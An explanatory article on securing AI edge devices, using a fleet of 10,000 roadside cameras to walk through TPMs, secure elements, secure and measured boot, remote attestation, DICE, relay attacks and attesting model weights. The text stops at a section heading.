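# Hardware-rooted attestation, tamper response and remote disabling of AI edge devices

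## Edge AI devices and the hardware that protects them

An AI edge device is a computer that runs its AI model locally, outside a guarded data centre. Examples include traffic cameras, warehouse robots, delivery drones and the computers that steer cars. Engineers run the model on the device mainly for speed, since a vehicle that has to brake cannot wait for a distant server to answer, and to avoid sending every frame of video across a network. *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the standards in this field, gives both reasons and describes a common compromise in which heavier work still goes to the cloud.

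Edge AI devices lack the protection of a locked room. For example, anyone with a ladder can open a camera mounted on a pole. Engineers try to compensate in several ways. Remote attestation gives a distant operator a signed report of the device's state. Tamper response makes the device act when someone breaks into it, most often by erasing its keys. Remote disabling stops a device from working, or from being trusted, after a failed check or an alarm. All of these depend on a root of trust, which is the hardware or fixed code that must be correct for the rest of the device to be trusted.

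Suppose a road authority has 10,000 roadside cameras. Each runs a vision model that spots stopped vehicles and wrong-way drivers, and sends alerts over the mobile network. A technician inspecting ten cameras a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to check them all. So the authority has to rely on the cameras to report their own state, but those reports are least reliable when somebody else controls the camera.

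### What an attacker may want

The model is the most obvious target on an edge AI device. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) surveys the threats to models on small connected devices. An attacker may steal the model by extraction, alter it, replace it, or plant a backdoor (a hidden rule that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears). Developers usually train the model in the cloud and send it to the device, so it needs protection both in transit and after it arrives.

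A camera's key is worth stealing because it may decrypt the model or prove the camera's identity to the authority's servers. If all 10,000 cameras share one key, a thief who extracts it from one camera can impersonate any of them. Giving each camera its own key limits the thief to impersonating that one camera. Separate keys protect the model less, because every camera holds the same model and a thief needs only one copy.

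Some attackers want a device's data, such as footage of faces, number plates and daily movements. Others want to control what the device does, for example to stop a camera from reporting a certain lorry or to make it join an attack on somebody else's website. If the device can move, an attacker who controls it may be able to injure people. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how digital failures in robots, drones and vehicles lead to physical harm. Its examples include false satellite positioning signals and false signals to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Neither of these attacks needs to change the machine's software. Similarly, a camera with a printed image taped over its lens would still start up with genuine software, so checking that software would not reveal the trick.

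### Four attackers

How much protection a camera needs depends on who is attacking it, and above all on how close that person can get.

The first attacker works over the network and never touches a camera, but can send it traffic, intercept its messages and exploit bugs in its software. This attacker's advantage is scale, since a bug in one camera is usually present in all 10,000. Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) gives this as the reason to protect even cheap devices. It notes that one hijacked device is mostly an annoyance, but that attackers have already combined many internet-connected cameras into a botnet, a group of machines controlled by one outsider.

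A passer-by attacking a pole-mounted camera has a few minutes and whatever equipment fits in a rucksack. That is enough to plug something into a service port, take out the storage card, or swap the whole camera for a lookalike. The passer-by may also have practised for weeks on an identical camera at home, and so could do more in those minutes than the short time suggests.

An attacker with a laboratory can take a camera away, or buy one second-hand, and work on it for months. They can cut the power, open the chips, measure their electrical emissions and ruin several units to learn how to break the next. The operator may notice that a camera has stopped communicating but cannot interrupt the work.

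The insider works for the maker or the operator. An insider who can sign software, load keys in the factory or edit the list of approved software may not need to break anything, because their malicious software carries a valid signature.

Standards bodies make a similar distinction by location. In *CRA Standards Unlocked*, Loiseaux (2026) presents the European standard she is helping to draft for hardened security devices. Its environments range from uncontrolled (an unattended cash machine or petrol pump) through controlled (a computer room with access control) to protected (a room for loading keys, open only to authorised staff). On this scale, the roadside pole is an uncontrolled environment, and the authority's signing keys belong in a protected one.

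### The TPM, secure element, HSM and TEE

A TPM (trusted platform module) is a standard security component that stores keys and boot measurements. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, which can be as small as five millimetres square and draw less than a tenth of a watt. A firmware TPM runs inside the main processor and offers the same commands. Either can generate a private key internally and use it without giving it to the operating system. A network attacker who has taken over the camera's software may therefore be able to request signatures, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The TPM also helps against a passer-by who takes the storage card, if the key that decrypts the card stays in the camera.

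Choosing between discrete and integrated TPMs involves a trade-off. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes discrete TPMs as more exposed to eavesdropping on the wires that connect them to the processor, but often better certified and better protected against tampering. Integrated TPMs largely avoid the exposed wires but may leak information through side channels such as timing. The Trusted Computing Group adds that someone can replace a discrete TPM with another, which in effect gives the device a new identity.

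A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that holds keys and uses them without releasing them. Bank cards and SIM cards contain one. It is the component designed most directly to resist a device holder who has a laboratory. The draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) covers chips meant to withstand physical and logical attack by people with significant resources and skills. It defines that resistance as AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the top two levels of a five-level scale in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Level 4 means resistance to attackers of moderate potential, and level 5 means resistance to those of high potential.

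An HSM (hardware security module) is a larger hardened unit, usually on the operator's or maker's side, that protects high-value signing keys and erases them if someone opens it. In the camera fleet, it would hold the key that signs software for all 10,000 devices. The enclosure is part of an HSM's security. According to Loiseaux, an enclosure that gives only environmental protection does not put a product in this class, so the camera's weatherproof box does not qualify. An HSM can stop an insider from stealing the signing key but not an authorised employee from using it to sign something malicious, so operators need to divide signing authority among several people.

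A TEE (trusted execution environment) is an area of the main processor isolated from the ordinary operating system. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2022) that even privileged software and debuggers should not be able to see the data inside it. This makes the TEE the natural place to handle the AI model, which is far too big for a TPM or a secure element. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 article describes a SecEdge product that works this way. The AI application is stored encrypted in the device's flash memory and locked to that device. Before it runs, a trusted program inside the TEE verifies it, decrypts it and loads it into working memory. The article is promotional and reports no attempt to break the protection, so it shows that such a system has been built but gives little evidence of how well it resists attack.

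| Component | Where it sits in the camera fleet | Attacker it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | On each camera's circuit board, or in firmware inside the main processor | Network attacker who controls the operating system; passer-by who takes the storage | Probing of the wires (discrete) or leaks from the shared processor (firmware) |
| Secure element | A small chip in each camera | Holder with a laboratory | The model and programs running on the main processor |
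| HSM | The operator's or maker's premises | Insider or intruder who wants to copy the signing key | Misuse by someone with authority to sign |
| TEE | Inside each camera's main processor | Network attacker who controls the operating system | Many physical attacks on the processor and its memory |

The names overlap. NIST calls the TPM a special type of HSM, while *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes product categories for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, classes TPMs as secure elements and puts HSMs in a separate category. A firmware TPM may also run inside a TEE. The resistance level is more informative to a buyer than the name. To fit the regulation's descriptions, a secure element must be designed for at least AVA_VAN.4, and a "tamper-resistant" processor for only AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3. The regulation sets no level for an ordinary processor with a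 TEE.

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi point out that a device containing only authentic chips may still be compromised if someone has modified or substituted another part. For example, a thief could leave the camera's TPM in place and replace the image sensor.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Both methods start from the same chain. When the camera powers up, a small piece of fixed code runs first and examines the next piece of code before handing over to it. Each piece does the same for the next, up to the operating system. The methods differ in what happens when a piece finds something unexpected.

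Secure boot stops a device from starting if its firmware fails a signature check. In an example from Loiseaux, code in read-only memory makes this check with a public key that the maker has burned permanently into the chip. Measured boot lets the software run but first records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, in a TPM register that later software cannot overwrite. The NSA calls the TPM "an observer by design", meaning that somebody else has to read the record and act on it.

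A passer-by might install last year's firmware on a camera. If that firmware has a known vulnerability but a valid signature from the maker, secure boot may well accept it, unless the designers also added a check against old versions. Measured boot records a hash that differs from the current one, so the authority can detect the old firmware remotely. Secure boot works better than measured boot against unsigned malware because it prevents the malware from running.

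Measured boot also needs a reference hash for each approved piece of software to compare its measurements against. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published these hashes, whereas the signature and revocation data behind secure boot were widely available and quickly updated. A road authority that builds its own camera software can compute the hashes for that software, but it depends on the supplier for those of the chip maker's firmware.

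NIST notes that a root of trust built into hardware, such as the fixed code at the start of either chain, is harder to alter than one in firmware but may also be impossible to patch. It advises keeping the root as small as possible.

### Tamper evidence, resistance, detection and response

Product descriptions often don't distinguish between the terms for tamper protection, and the European Commission's regulation lists "tamper evidence, resistance or response" without defining any of them. Tamper evidence is a lasting mark that an inspector can find afterwards, such as a broken seal. Tamper resistance makes the intrusion slower or more expensive, for instance with hard resin poured over the chips. Tamper detection uses a sensor to register the intrusion as it happens, and tamper response is what the device then does.

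Tamper evidence alone is of little use for cameras on poles, since nobody may look at the seal for four years. Tamper detection helps only if the alarm reaches someone or triggers a response on the device, and a thief can cut both the power and the mobile link. The response therefore usually needs its own battery. Tamper resistance still matters in a device that can respond, because the longer the resin delays the attacker, the more time the device has to erase its keys.

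### How the layers depend on each other

At power-up, each stage of the camera's software measures the next, and the TPM stores the results. The TPM then signs them with a key unique to that camera, and the camera sends them to a remote verifier, which compares them with the reference values. If they match, the authority's server may release the key that decrypts the model. If they do not match, or if a tamper sensor has raised an alarm, the authority may withhold the key, cut the camera off from the network or shut it down. Each step relies on the ones before it, so a flaw in the first code to run lets an attacker record false measurements, which the TPM will then sign. A stolen signing key allows a compromised camera to pass off a healthy camera's report as its own. An overly strict verifier or a faulty sensor can lead the authority to disable cameras that have not been tampered with, which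 is itself a danger in a fleet of 10,000.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence for claims about these layers varies widely in strength. A specification sets out what a compliant part must do, but it does not show that a given camera does it. The Trusted Computing Group says that it specifies components, leaves the system to the designer, and holds vendors responsible for making their products secure. A certificate is stronger evidence because evaluators have tested the product against an attacker of a stated strength, though they usually test one chip or module at a time.

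A formal proof can rule out whole classes of attack, but only under its assumptions, which often include that the key never leaves the chip. A single successful laboratory attack can disprove that assumption. Judging which of the four attackers could repeat the attack also requires knowing how long it took, what the equipment cost and how many chips the researchers destroyed. A working prototype shows that a design is feasible and roughly how much it slows the device and how much memory it uses, but it has usually been tested on one board and without a serious attempt to defeat it.

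Flaws in products already on sale show which mistakes real manufacturers make, but they are a poor guide to how common those mistakes are, since researchers find flaws only where they look. Tamper experiments can measure the rates of false alarms and missed tampering, though a sensor that works well in a laboratory may not do so on a roadside pole exposed to frost and vibration from lorries. Real shutdowns are the only direct evidence of how disabling a device affects owners and bystanders. Few cases are known, and they over-represent shutdowns that went badly enough to make the news.

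## What the specifications guarantee: measured boot and remote attestation

Suppose camera 4,217 of the 10,000 loses power in a thunderstorm and restarts an hour later. The camera uses a Jetson, a small computer board that NVIDIA sells for running AI models in robots, cameras and other machines. The road authority needs to know which software the camera has started before sending it the key that decrypts the vision model.

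### From power-on to the first measurement

The Jetson's processor first runs code stored in its read-only memory. According to NVIDIA's developer guide *Secure Boot*, this boot ROM checks the signature on the code that runs next, using public keys that the camera's maker has fixed in fuses. A fuse is a bit that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Once the maker burns the SecurityMode fuse, the chip blocks most further changes, so a thief cannot install their own key. The maker cannot easily install a new key either, so it needs spares from the start. The newer Jetson Thor boards accept 16 keys, of which the maker can revoke 15.

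The fuse-based check ends at UEFI, the bootloader that starts the operating system. UEFI checks what it loads against different keys, which the maker has to set up separately. If the maker only burns the fuses, someone who can write to the camera's storage may still be able to replace the operating system.

The camera also measures its software as it starts. On the Jetson Orin boards, the three most important pieces are an early bootloader called MB2, the small trusted operating system that runs inside the TEE, and UEFI. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that takes their files and computes the value an unmodified board should report.

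The TPM does not take these measurements itself. Another component has to feed them in, as *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) points out. The root of trust that takes the first measurement is often bigger than a single small program. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a processor may have to load its microcode and start its memory controller before it can compute a hash, and everything involved in those steps is part of the root of trust, which nobody checks.

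The Jetson's TPM is firmware that runs inside the trusted operating system, so it is not yet available when MB2 starts. NVIDIA's *fTPM Boot Flow* explains that an event log holds the early measurements until the firmware TPM is running and can record them. According to NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning*, MB2 hands over this log, including the entry for MB2 itself. A malicious MB2 could therefore substitute the hash of a genuine one. The boot ROM's signature check prevents this, so measured boot on this board is only as trustworthy as secure boot. A discrete TPM avoids the delay because it can accept measurements as soon as the board has power.

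### The extend rule

Software can change a PCR in only one way, by extending it:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here m is the hash of the next piece of software, the two bars mean "joined to", and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. The register starts at zero when the TPM resets. In a simplified three-stage boot, camera 4,217 computes:

PCR_1 = H(0 || m_MB2)

PCR_2 = H(PCR_1 || m_trusted OS)

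PCR_3 = H(PCR_2 || m_UEFI)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 3, adds m and keeps the last two digits. The three approved pieces have the hashes 12, 45 and 78.

| What the camera starts | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software (12, 45, 78) | 12 | 81 | 21 |
| Altered trusted operating system (12, 46, 78) | 12 | 82 | 24 |
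| First two pieces in the wrong order (45, 12, 78) | 45 | 47 | 19 |

A change in the second stage alters the final value, even though the third stage is genuine. Order matters as well.

The toy version also shows why the hash function must be strong. Malware in the altered trusted operating system could hide the change by extending the register with 75 instead of 78 for the third stage, which would make the final value 21 again. With SHA-256, no known method of finding such a value is much better than guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts. The malware cannot undo the second measurement either, because only a reset returns the register to zero, and a reset also restarts the measurements.

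The final value alone does not show which piece changed, so the camera keeps the event log, which lists every measurement, the PCR it went into and often a readable hint such as the bootloader's version number. A TPM also has many PCRs, and designers assign different layers of software to different ones, so an operating system update can leave the firmware's PCRs unchanged.

### A certificate for each camera

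The measurements are useful only if the authority can tell that a real TPM signed them. A discrete TPM comes from its manufacturer with an endorsement key and a certificate for that key. A firmware TPM starts out as the same program on every board, so somebody has to give each copy its own identity in the factory.

NVIDIA describes how this works on the Jetson. The camera's maker generates a random 256-bit secret, called KDK0, and burns it into the fuses of camera 4,217. Each time the camera starts, its early boot code feeds the secret through a key derivation function (KDF), which turns one secret into another without revealing the first:

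Silicon_ID = KDF(KDK0, serial number)

fTPM_seed = KDF(Silicon_ID, constant)

On the first start, the trusted operating system continues the chain:

root_seed = KDF(fTPM_seed, constant)

endorsement_seed = KDF(root_seed, serial number, random salt)

The firmware TPM stores the endorsement seed and generates its endorsement key from it. The salt is in an encrypted block of data that the factory loads onto that one camera.

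These steps always give the same result, so the maker can run them on a factory server before the camera is first switched on. The server works out the public half of the endorsement key and sends it to a certificate authority, which signs a certificate. The encrypted block that holds the salt also holds this certificate, and a script copies the certificate into the firmware TPM's storage. NVIDIA supports only this offline method so far, but plans an online one in which the camera would prove its identity to the certificate authority.

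The factory server briefly holds everything it would need to impersonate the camera. NVIDIA tells makers to discard KDK0 once they have produced the fuse data and the certificate, but the road authority has no technical way to check that they did.

A software update can also break the link between key and certificate. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that release 38.4 of the Jetson software generates the RSA endorsement key in a way incompatible with release 36.4.4. A maker who upgrades can keep the old firmware TPM, switch to the elliptic-curve endorsement key, or issue new keys and certificates. If the maker of the road authority's cameras overlooked this, 10,000 untampered cameras could fail attestation after a routine upgrade.

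### Tying the attestation key to the endorsement key

The TPM normally creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes, because the endorsement key is permanent and would let every service that received a quote recognise the same machine. The attestation key can sign only reports that the TPM itself has put together, so malware on the camera can request a quote but cannot get the key to sign a false one.

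The authority then needs to know that the attestation key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. The usual exchange works like this:

1. The camera sends the certificate authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of its new attestation key.
2. The certificate authority checks the certificate. It then makes up a random secret and encrypts it for the endorsement key, in a package that also names the attestation key by its hash.
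3. The TPM opens the package with its private endorsement key. It releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key that the package names.
4. The camera sends the secret back, and the certificate authority signs a certificate for the attestation key.

An impostor that copied camera 4,217's endorsement certificate would fail at the third step, because the certificate contains the public key but not the private key.

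A road authority could skip most of this by using an arrangement the Trusted Computing Group describes for network equipment, in which the manufacturer signs certificates for both an identity key and an attestation key before shipping. This gives up the privacy that a personal computer needs, but an authority doesn't need that privacy when identifying its own cameras.

### The keys that never leave the maker's premises

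Everything described so far depends on two private keys kept outside the cameras. One signs the firmware, and the other signs the endorsement certificates. Both belong in an HSM, and the consequences of a theft would depend on which key was stolen.

A thief with the firmware-signing key could write a malicious MB2 that every camera in the fleet would accept. On a Jetson, that MB2 could also misreport its own hash, so both secure boot and measured boot would fail. A thief with the certificate key could not change what any real camera runs, but could certify an endorsement key that exists only in a program on a laptop, and that program could report any PCR values. It is therefore useful for the verifier to keep its own list of the 10,000 genuine endorsement keys, because it would then still reject the laptop.

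NVIDIA requires HSM support on the server that generates the firmware TPM's secrets, and requires the certificate authority to confirm that a key belongs to the firmware TPM before signing. For development and testing, the software includes a simulated certificate authority that creates its own root key. Its certificates have the right format, but outsiders have no reason to trust that root. The device maker has to connect a real certificate authority for production.

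According to the Orin edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, the company that designs the firmware TPM can send the fuse data to the factory as encrypted and signed files, so workers can burn each camera's secret without handling it in readable form. A test option leaves the encryption off, so a maker who copied the test commands into production would lose this protection.

### The quote and the verifier's checks

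Camera 4,217 has started and connected to the authority's verifier, which sends it a fresh random number, often called a nonce. The TPM signs that number together with the chosen PCR values, and the camera returns the signed quote with its event log and certificate. The verifier then makes five checks.

1. The attestation key's certificate must lead back to a root that the authority accepts, and must belong to the camera that the authority has on its list as number 4,217.
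2. The signature on the quote must match that key. Otherwise somebody could have altered the PCR values on the way.
3. The random number in the quote must be the one the verifier has just sent. This stops an attacker from recording a good quote on Monday and replaying it on Tuesday, after changing the software.
4. The verifier runs the event log through the extend rule and must arrive at the signed PCR values. The log itself carries no signature, so malware can delete or edit an entry, but the sums will then come out wrong.
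5. Each measurement in the log must match a reference value. The Trusted Computing Group requires a trusted authority to sign the file of reference values, since an attacker who could edit it could add the hash of their own malware.

Including a random number in the quote proves only that the signature is recent, but the measurements still date from the last boot. If a camera booted in March and an attacker took over its running software in June, the camera could still send a valid, freshly signed quote in July that describes its state in March. Detecting changes made after boot requires other methods.

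### PCRs with nothing to compare against

As the NSA found, few vendors publish the reference values that the fifth check needs. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*, which covers a data-centre switch with a discrete TPM, lists the eight PCRs that the switch reports and marks whether each has a reference:

| PCR | What it measures | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core firmware | Yes |
| 1 | Platform configuration | No |
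| 2 | UEFI drivers and applications | No |
| 3 | Configuration of those drivers and applications | No |
| 4 | Bootloaders | No |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration and partition table | No |
| 6 | Manufacturer's own data | No |
| 7 | Secure boot policy and signing authorities | Yes |

Only two of the eight platform configuration registers (PCRs) have a published reference value. If someone replaced a bootloader, PCR 4 would change and the TPM would sign the new value correctly, but the customer would have no published value to compare it with. PCR 7 helps a little because it shows whether the switch enforced signatures and whose signatures it accepted, so it can rule out an unsigned bootloader. It would not reveal an old bootloader that has a known flaw and a valid signature from the same authority.

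Customers can produce their own reference values by recording a machine's measurements when they believe it is clean. NVIDIA's Jetson instructions use this method for some PCRs. They include a tool that computes PCR 0 from the software files, which doesn't require trusting any particular board. For the PCRs that UEFI fills, the customer reads the event log from a board and saves it for later comparison. If that board was already compromised, its malware becomes part of the approved list. A road authority should therefore record the values from a board that it has just loaded itself, and compare several boards before trusting the result.

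### Who does what, and in what format

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes numbered documents, called RFCs, on how internet systems should work. Birkholz and colleagues wrote RFC 9334, which gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation.

| Role in RFC 9334 | In the camera fleet | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Camera 4,217 | Evidence, meaning the quote and event log |
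| Endorser | The maker that certifies the TPM | A signed statement that the attesting hardware is genuine |
| Reference value provider | The teams that build the firmware and camera software | The expected hashes |
| Verifier | The authority's attestation server | A result, such as pass or fail |
| Relying party | The server that holds the model's key | The decision to release the key or keep it |

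The verifier reports what it found, and the relying party decides what to do about it, so the same failed check might lead one server to withhold the model and another to keep accepting traffic alerts while a technician investigates.

Birkholz and colleagues give protecting AI models as an example use. After a successful check, a manufacturer's server sends the device either the model or a key to an encrypted copy already on the device. They also describe two ways to deliver the verdict. In the "background-check" model, the camera sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the camera gets a signed verdict from the verifier and presents it to any server that requests it. The passport model saves work, but the verdict can go out of date while the camera is still using it.

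RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a standard, and does not specify a message format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, is a proposed internet standard that defines one. The token is a signed set of claims, each with a name and a value. It can use JSON, a text format that people can read, or CBOR, a compact binary format better suited to small devices. A short example in the document has five claims: the random number, a unique device ID, a number identifying the manufacturer, the software's name, and the software's version.

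Lundblade and colleagues require the random number to contain at least 64 bits of randomness, which is ample for the camera fleet. If the authority asked every camera for a token every hour for a year, the chance that any camera would receive the same number twice would be about one in 48 million.

The standard guarantees much less about security. RFC 9711 (Lundblade et al.) makes no claim compulsory for every use and sets no minimum level of protection for the device. The signing key may be in a TPM or secure element, or protected only by ordinary software. In the RFC's example, the software name and version are plain text, whereas a measured boot would supply a hash. A camera could meet the standard while sending signed claims about itself with no measurements to support them. A buyer who asks for "RFC 9711 attestation" therefore still has to specify which measurements the token must contain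 and where the key must be stored.

The verifier's verdict can be just as vague. The verifier may reduce everything to a pass or fail, or forward some claims without checking them. Lundblade and colleagues leave each relying party to find out which rules its verifier follows.

### Sealing a secret to a boot state

Remote attestation needs a network connection, so camera 4,217 cannot request its model key if the storm has also knocked out the mobile mast. Sealing is a local alternative. The maker or the authority encrypts the key so that the TPM will release it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values. If the camera starts approved software, the values match and the model loads, but if someone has altered a measured component, the TPM does not release the key.

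Updating the trusted operating system changes PCR 0, so a key sealed to the old value will stay locked after the next restart. To avoid this, the authority has to seal the key to the new value before the update takes effect, or use a TPM policy that accepts any set of PCR values the authority has signed. Sealing only to the PCRs that matter reduces the problem, which is one reason to give each layer its own register.

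Sealing also doesn't help much against theft of the whole camera. Unless the policy also requires something else, such as a password, the TPM checks only the boot state. If a thief takes camera 4,217 home and switches it on with its software untouched, the TPM releases the key and the model loads into memory. The thief still has to extract the model, but can work on the running device in private. If a server holds the key instead, the authority can refuse to send it to a camera it knows is missing, but the camera loses the ability to keep working when the network fails.

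### DICE, for chips too small for a TPM

A five-dollar sensor may have no room for a TPM, so the Trusted Computing Group designed DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) for such devices. DICE needs little hardware beyond a secret number unique to the chip and a latch that hides that number soon after power-on.

A TPM records measurements in a register, whereas DICE mixes them into the device's keys. The first code to run hashes the unique secret together with the hash of the next layer. It passes the result to that layer as a new secret and closes the latch. Every later layer repeats the step:

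secret_next = H(secret_current || H(next layer's code))

Each layer also signs a certificate that contains the next layer's hash, then erases its own secret before handing over control. After start-up, the device holds a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. The verifier reads the hashes from the chain and sends a random number for the last layer to sign. As with a TPM, that signature shows the answer is fresh.

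If an attacker alters the third layer of software, the second layer, which is still genuine, hashes the altered code and passes on a different secret. The third layer's keys change, and its new certificate lists a hash that doesn't match the genuine code's. The attacker can't work out the original secret, because the second layer's own secret is gone by the time the altered code runs.

The same rule helps with recovery. If a bug in the third layer leaks that layer's secret, the maker can fix the bug. The fix changes the layer's hash, which gives it a new secret that the attacker cannot calculate from the old one. A leak from the second layer is worse, because anyone who has that layer's secret can calculate the secrets of all the layers above it. To recover, the maker has to update the second layer itself.

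DICE relies on software to erase each secret properly, whereas a TPM always keeps its keys in protected storage. The Trusted Computing Group has added an optional protected component that holds the secrets between layers, which requires extra hardware or firmware. A version without public-key cryptography needs fewer resources, but its verifier must hold a copy of each device's unique secret, so anyone who broke into the verifier could impersonate the whole fleet.

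NVIDIA uses DICE in its BlueField-3 network processor. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. The first three come with the firmware image, the factory writes the fourth into protected memory, and the chip generates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

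MARS (Measurement and Attestation Roots), which falls between DICE and a full TPM, is a small block of circuitry with TPM-style registers and quotes. It can include hardware sensor readings in a signed quote. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that the signature shows that nobody changed the reading after the sensor reported it, but not that the reading was accurate.

### What a pass proves

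If camera 4,217 passes all five checks, the authority knows that a key certified as belonging to this camera's TPM signed the expected hashes after the verifier sent its random number. This depends on the key never having left the TPM, and researchers have extracted keys from some TPMs in the laboratory. It also depends on the first code to run having recorded accurate measurements, which a flaw in the Jetson's early boot code could prevent.

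A pass does not show that the software is free of flaws, because a hash only identifies the program. If the approved vision software has a bug that lets a network attacker take control, all 10,000 cameras will still report the approved hash. Once a fix is released, attestation shows the authority which cameras have installed it.

Remote attestation also does not show that the case or the parts inside are unaltered, since the PCRs contain only hashes of code and settings. The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate partly addresses this. The manufacturer lists the components it installed, so the owner can compare them with those now in the device. This can reveal a replacement part that reports a different serial number, but not a part that reports no identity or copies the original's.

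### The relay problem

A pass also doesn't show that the device that answered is the one on the pole. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, called an attack that exploits this gap a cuckoo attack. In his example, Alice wants to check the computer in front of her, but malware on it passes her questions to a second machine, owned by the attacker, that has a genuine TPM and clean software. The second machine sends back its own valid certificate and correct hashes, so Alice concludes that her computer is safe.

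The attack works because an endorsement certificate guarantees that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, without specifying which computer that TPM is in. Parno set out the reasoning in formal logic to find the faulty step. Alice knows that nobody has tampered with her computer's hardware, and her computer reports that it contains a certain TPM. If she accepts the report, she can deduce that the TPM, and therefore the computer, is safe. But the TPM is in the attacker's machine, where it is open to physical attack, so the same rules also imply that her computer can't be trusted. The contradiction disappears only if she stops relying on the computer's report of which TPM it contains.

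Neither unplugging the network nor timing the answers solves this problem. If Alice unplugs the network, the malware cannot reach the second machine. But Parno points out that the attacker has that machine's TPM, may be able to extract its private key, and could give the key to the malware in advance. Alice could time the answers because a relayed reply has further to travel, but the TPMs of 2008 took at least half a second to identify themselves, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth about four times. Even with a faster TPM, timing would not work for a camera on a mobile network, because a ten-millisecond variation in the network's delay could hide a relay some 1,500 kilometres away.

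Parno considered better fixes, including a special port that connects directly to the TPM, and a barcode on the case that encodes a hash of the machine's key. A user would scan the barcode with a phone and reject answers signed with any other key. He found none of these fixes fully satisfactory. The port would need new hardware across the industry, and an attacker could stick a different barcode over the original on a machine in a public place.

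The road authority is better placed than Alice because it buys its cameras in bulk. It can get the list of endorsement keys directly from the manufacturer, and its installers can record which camera goes on which pole. An attacker who buys a similar camera and relays its answers will then fail the first check, because that camera's key is not the one listed under number 4,217.

The list does not stop an attacker who takes camera 4,217 itself. The attacker could hang a lookalike on the pole, keep the real camera running in a van, and pass the verifier's requests to it. The key, hashes and random number would all be correct, while the lookalike sent the authority whatever pictures the attacker chose. To catch this, the authority has to send someone to look at the camera on the pole, or buy cameras that erase their keys when they detect that they have been removed.

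## Proofs and prototypes: attesting the AI model and the running program

When camera 4,217 passes its boot check, the authority knows which firmware and trusted operating system started it, but may know nothing about its vision model. An ordinary program usually reads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from storage once the operating system is running. The boot measurements are complete by then, so an attacker could swap in weights that overlook wrong-way lorries without changing any boot PCR. Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a device can attest its model version only if something measures the model too, and that not all deployments do this.

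Software can also change after the camera has measured it, as when an attacker takes over a camera months after it booted. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking more often reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because malware can arrive just after one check and delete itself before the next.

### Measuring the model as it loads

Linux can continue measuring after boot with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a program starts or opens a file, the kernel checks whether a policy covers the file. If so, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a PCR, normally number 10. The verifier then checks the list against a quote, as it does with the boot log.

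IMA's standard policy covers programs, libraries and any file that the administrator account reads. A vision program that runs under an ordinary account could therefore load its weights unmeasured, unless the authority adds a rule for them. The verifier also has more work than with boot measurements, because programs start in a slightly different order each time. PCR 10 therefore has no single correct value, and the verifier has to look up every entry in the list. An attacker who takes over the kernel can stop IMA from measuring anything new, although the hashes already in the PCR stay there.

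Sokolov tested model measurement on an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the chip. Sokolov extended register PCR 3 with a digest that stood in for the model, then repeated the boot with a different digest. The second quote had a valid signature but the wrong register value, so the verifier flagged it. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but it used neither a real chip nor a real model file, so it gives no evidence about resistance to attack.

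Baciu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, built a fuller version on an STM32H573I-DK, a development board with a 250 MHz microcontroller and a TEE. Their model detects abnormal machine sounds. When the board receives a request, it returns two tokens in the EAT format. One describes the hardware and firmware and is signed with the chip maker's key. The other describes the model, including its version and hash, and is signed with the device maker's key. The model token also contains a hash of the hardware token, so an attacker can't combine tokens from two devices.

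The board produced both tokens in 27.8 milliseconds, but it used a model hash that the maker had stored at the factory, so the token containing that hash would not reveal a later change to the model. If the board hashes the model again and describes its layers, attestation can take up to six times as long as an inference, which Baciu and colleagues assume takes 15 to 20 milliseconds.

The security analysis is informal and concentrates on attackers who intercept or alter messages. It does not cover malware in the application that runs the model. That application sends the model to the secure firmware for hashing, 12 kilobytes at a time, so the malware could presumably send a clean copy while running a different model.

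Baciu and colleagues also put the model inside the firmware image, which lets secure boot check it. This is probably the simplest way to cover the model, but it turns every model update into a firmware update. It also halves the space for the model, from about 1,282 to 641 kilobytes, because the board keeps room for a second firmware image during updates.

As with other software, a fresh, correct hash shows only which model the camera has loaded, not whether the model behaves well, so the authority has to test the model's behaviour before approving the hash.

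### What VRASED proves

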